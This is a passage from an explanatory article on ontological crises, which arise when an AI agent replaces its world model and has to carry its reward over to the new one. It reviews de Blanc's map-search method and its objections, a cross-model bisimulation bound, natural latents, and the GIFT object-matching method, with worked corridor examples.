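The total error is also a poor guide to whether the reward has ended up in the right place. A map that swaps the two rooms has no error but puts the reward in the wrong room. In the corridor, the best map predicts that a step left from the middle cell reaches the second cell with probability only 0.35 and jumps to the left end with probability 0.51, yet it transfers the reward at the right end correctly.

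Each map needs an entry for every pair of old and new states, so matching a thousand states to a million takes a billion entries. De Blanc acknowledges that the method isn't tractable for large models. He also leaves open how to handle continuous states, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors.

Repeatedly translating a reward between models spreads it across cells. Translating the reward on the second cell into the five-cell model and back gives 0.851 on the old second cell and 0.142 on the third. After ten such round trips, the rewards are about 0.47 and 0.45, so the agent values the two cells almost equally. Keeping the original reward and translating it directly into each new model avoids this accumulated error. De Blanc similarly suggests that the programmer specify a utility function on one model and have the system translate it to all the others before anyone turns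 the agent on.

### Objections to the procedure

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a 2011 discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. The full objective is symmetric because it includes both directions, so swapping the two models along with their maps leaves the total unchanged. The choice of divergence still matters, because the penalty for ruling out an outcome that is possible under the other model is infinite, which favours maps that spread probability over more outcomes.

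One quibble in a later forum reply is that φ usually comes with the new model. For example, evidence that convinces a scientist to adopt special relativity also shows how the new velocities relate to the old ones. When φ can be derived this way, that is better than searching for it. But a neural network that learns a new model from data may provide no derivation, and learning that a corridor has five cells doesn't show which one is extra.

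The larger quibble is that U(φ(s)) may not be what anyone wants even if φ is right. Suppose an agent knows of positions 0 to 9 and its utility is the position number. It then learns that there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten for each old one. The translated utility rises by 1 every ten positions, so the agent has no reason to go beyond position 90, though its designers probably wanted it to go to 99. The reply proposes that the agent use a prior over utility functions and pick the most probable one whose average over each block equals the old utility. A prior that favours smooth functions could give (s − 4.5)/10.

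A probabilistic φ can also produce smooth utilities, as it does in the corridor, but their smoothness reflects how the states behave rather than what the person prefers. A prior has a similar weakness. In the tidy room, the smoothest reward with an average of 0.5 gives 0.5 to both stored and discarded toys, which repeats the original mistake. The prior has to come from the person, and the reply concedes that nobody knows how to construct it in general.

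A more basic objection is that some agents never have an ontological crisis. If designers define an agent's prior beliefs and its utility over the same set of states, evidence can change the probabilities of the states but can't replace the states themselves. The agent either becomes more and more confused or explains its observations in terms of those states, as the corridor agent does when it assumes that moves fail. Its utility still applies, although it may no longer refer to what the designers meant.

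This is right about agents of that kind, but they still have a translation problem. The corridor agent's uncertainty about which old cell it is in plays the same role as φ and can be wrong in the same ways. De Blanc's procedure is for agents that replace their models, for example because a new one predicts better.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the problem is several problems. Sometimes the new model is just more or less detailed than the old one, as in the corridor. Sometimes the old and new concepts are incommensurable, or the context changes while the level of detail stays the same. For example, the same pointing gesture can be neutral in one culture and insulting in another, so a map based on movement alone would transfer the wrong reward, however well it scored.

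### A bisimulation metric across two models

A bisimulation metric normally compares states within one model. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define one between a state x of an old model and a state s of a new one:

d(x,s) = max_a [ |R(x,a) − R′(s,a)| + γK_d(P(·|x,a), P′(·|s,a)) ]

K_d is again the Kantorovich distance. The optimal values of x and s differ by at most d(x,s). If an agent follows an optimal old policy in the new model by looking up φ(s), its value loss is at most

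(2/(1 − γ)) × max_s d(φ(s),s)

If the old policy is suboptimal, the bound grows by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times that policy's loss in the old model. The bound is smallest when φ maps each new state to the nearest old one. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the metric to models with different actions. Transferring a policy between such models also requires an action map.

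The first paper tested the bound on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, with 100 trials for each of nine discount factors. The bound always held, while an earlier measure of similarity sometimes fell below the true loss. But like the bounds on one model, it can be too loose to be useful. Suppose both corridors have a reward of 1 per step at the right end, and γ = 0.9. Matching each new cell to the nearest old one then aligns the corridors from the right, so the new fifth, fourth and third cells match the old fourth, third and second, and the remaining two match the old first cell. This map is sensible for that reward, and the transferred policy, "always go right", loses nothing. But the largest distance is 3.84, so the bound on the loss is 77, although no policy can earn more than 10.

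If the reward were at the left end, the nearest cells would be found by counting from the left. Unlike de Blanc's map, this one depends on the reward, so the agent needs R′, the unknown in the transfer problem, before it can find φ. Setting both rewards to zero doesn't help, because every distance is then zero however much the transitions differ. If the agent uses the lifted reward as R′, the rewards of matched states agree automatically, so it can't use the metric to detect that φ has matched the wrong states.

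The metric is therefore more useful for checking a transfer than for making one. Given a candidate φ and its lifted reward, a small distance guarantees that an old plan still earns nearly as much of that reward as possible. If the person also rates some of the new states directly, comparing those ratings with the lifted reward can reveal a bad match.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when one agent can be sure that its concepts have a counterpart in another agent's model. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, which the agent infers but doesn't observe. In both models, X1 and X2 are independent once the latent's value is known, a condition called mediation.

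Alice's latent is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X1 alone is enough to determine it, and so is X2 alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this is exactly the condition under which Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever latent Bob uses:

1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Both observations contain the information needed to determine it. Anything the observations share has to pass through Bob's latent, because they are independent once it is known. Bob's latent therefore contains that information too.
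2. Suppose Bob's latent always determines Alice's. Bob could simply use X1 as his latent, or X2, since either satisfies mediation. Each of them must then determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Any moderately large portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the fine details of distant portions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that should maintain a temperature. If the agent's new physics makes the same predictions about two distant portions of gas and explains why they agree, the latent variables in that physics must approximately determine the temperature, so a reward that depends only on temperature has a counterpart in the new model.

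The result tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, and the theorem shows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

For a reward, the size of a mistake matters as well as its probability. An agent with 0.12 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact can get it wrong up to 6% of the time. If the fact were whether the toys are in storage or in the bin, and those outcomes differed in value by 5, the average error in the reward could be as high as 0.3.

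An agent usually changes its model because the old one predicted badly, so requiring the old and new models to agree on predictions is demanding. The two corridor models disagree about how many moves it takes to cross, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the old second cell has a counterpart. But the theorem requires agreement only about the two chosen observations, so it can still apply to the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly.

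Many variables also fail the redundancy condition. Natural latents are most likely to exist for properties that last or that leave traces in several places. If a road stayed icy all winter, the success rates of fast deliveries in the first and second halves of the season would each reveal the ice. A detail that shows up in only one observation has no such guarantee, even if the person cares a lot about it. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find the right variable in the new model.

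### When no map fits

Sometimes the new model contains nothing that matches the goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. An agent can apply it only if it can recognise both John Smith and his health in its learned model. Pärnpuu describes an agent that has to find someone's sister and learns that there is no sister. A search for the nearest match might return a cousin, but the agent should report that the goal is based on a mistake.

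A map between models is more useful if it allows "no match" as an answer. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does this for robots that encounter new objects. A language model infers the purpose behind a person's demonstrations, such as packing art supplies, and matches each new object to an old one that serves the same purpose. Modelling clay can then replace a paintbrush, while a toothbrush goes into a "distractor" class. The robot reuses its old reward without retraining. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching by appearance or word similarity.

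This method checks meaning, which de Blanc's method leaves out, but it doesn't check whether matched objects behave alike. Treating an unmatched object as a distractor is also safer for some goals than for others. If a robot overlooks a pencil while packing a bag, the bag is incomplete, but a robot that has learned to keep drinks away from electronics may carry coffee over a new device that it fails to recognise as electronic.

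A designer can find doubtful matches by running the search from many starting points and comparing the best maps state by state. Where the maps agree on a state and the match makes sense to the person, the agent can use the lifted reward. Where the maps disagree, or a state maps to old states with very different rewards, the agent should ask the person. In the corridor with a reward on the second cell, it would need to ask only about the middle cell. Until the person answers, the agent can assume the worst about the doubtful states. Alternatively, it can predict outcomes with the new model and evaluate them with the old one, as long as it can still interpret its observations using the old model.

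The agent should make these checks before it acts on the translated reward. *LessWrong's Ontological Crisis* points out that a change of ontology can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. People tend to notice a badly scrambled reward quickly because it produces strange behaviour, but an almost correct one can pass for the original in every situation they have thought to test.
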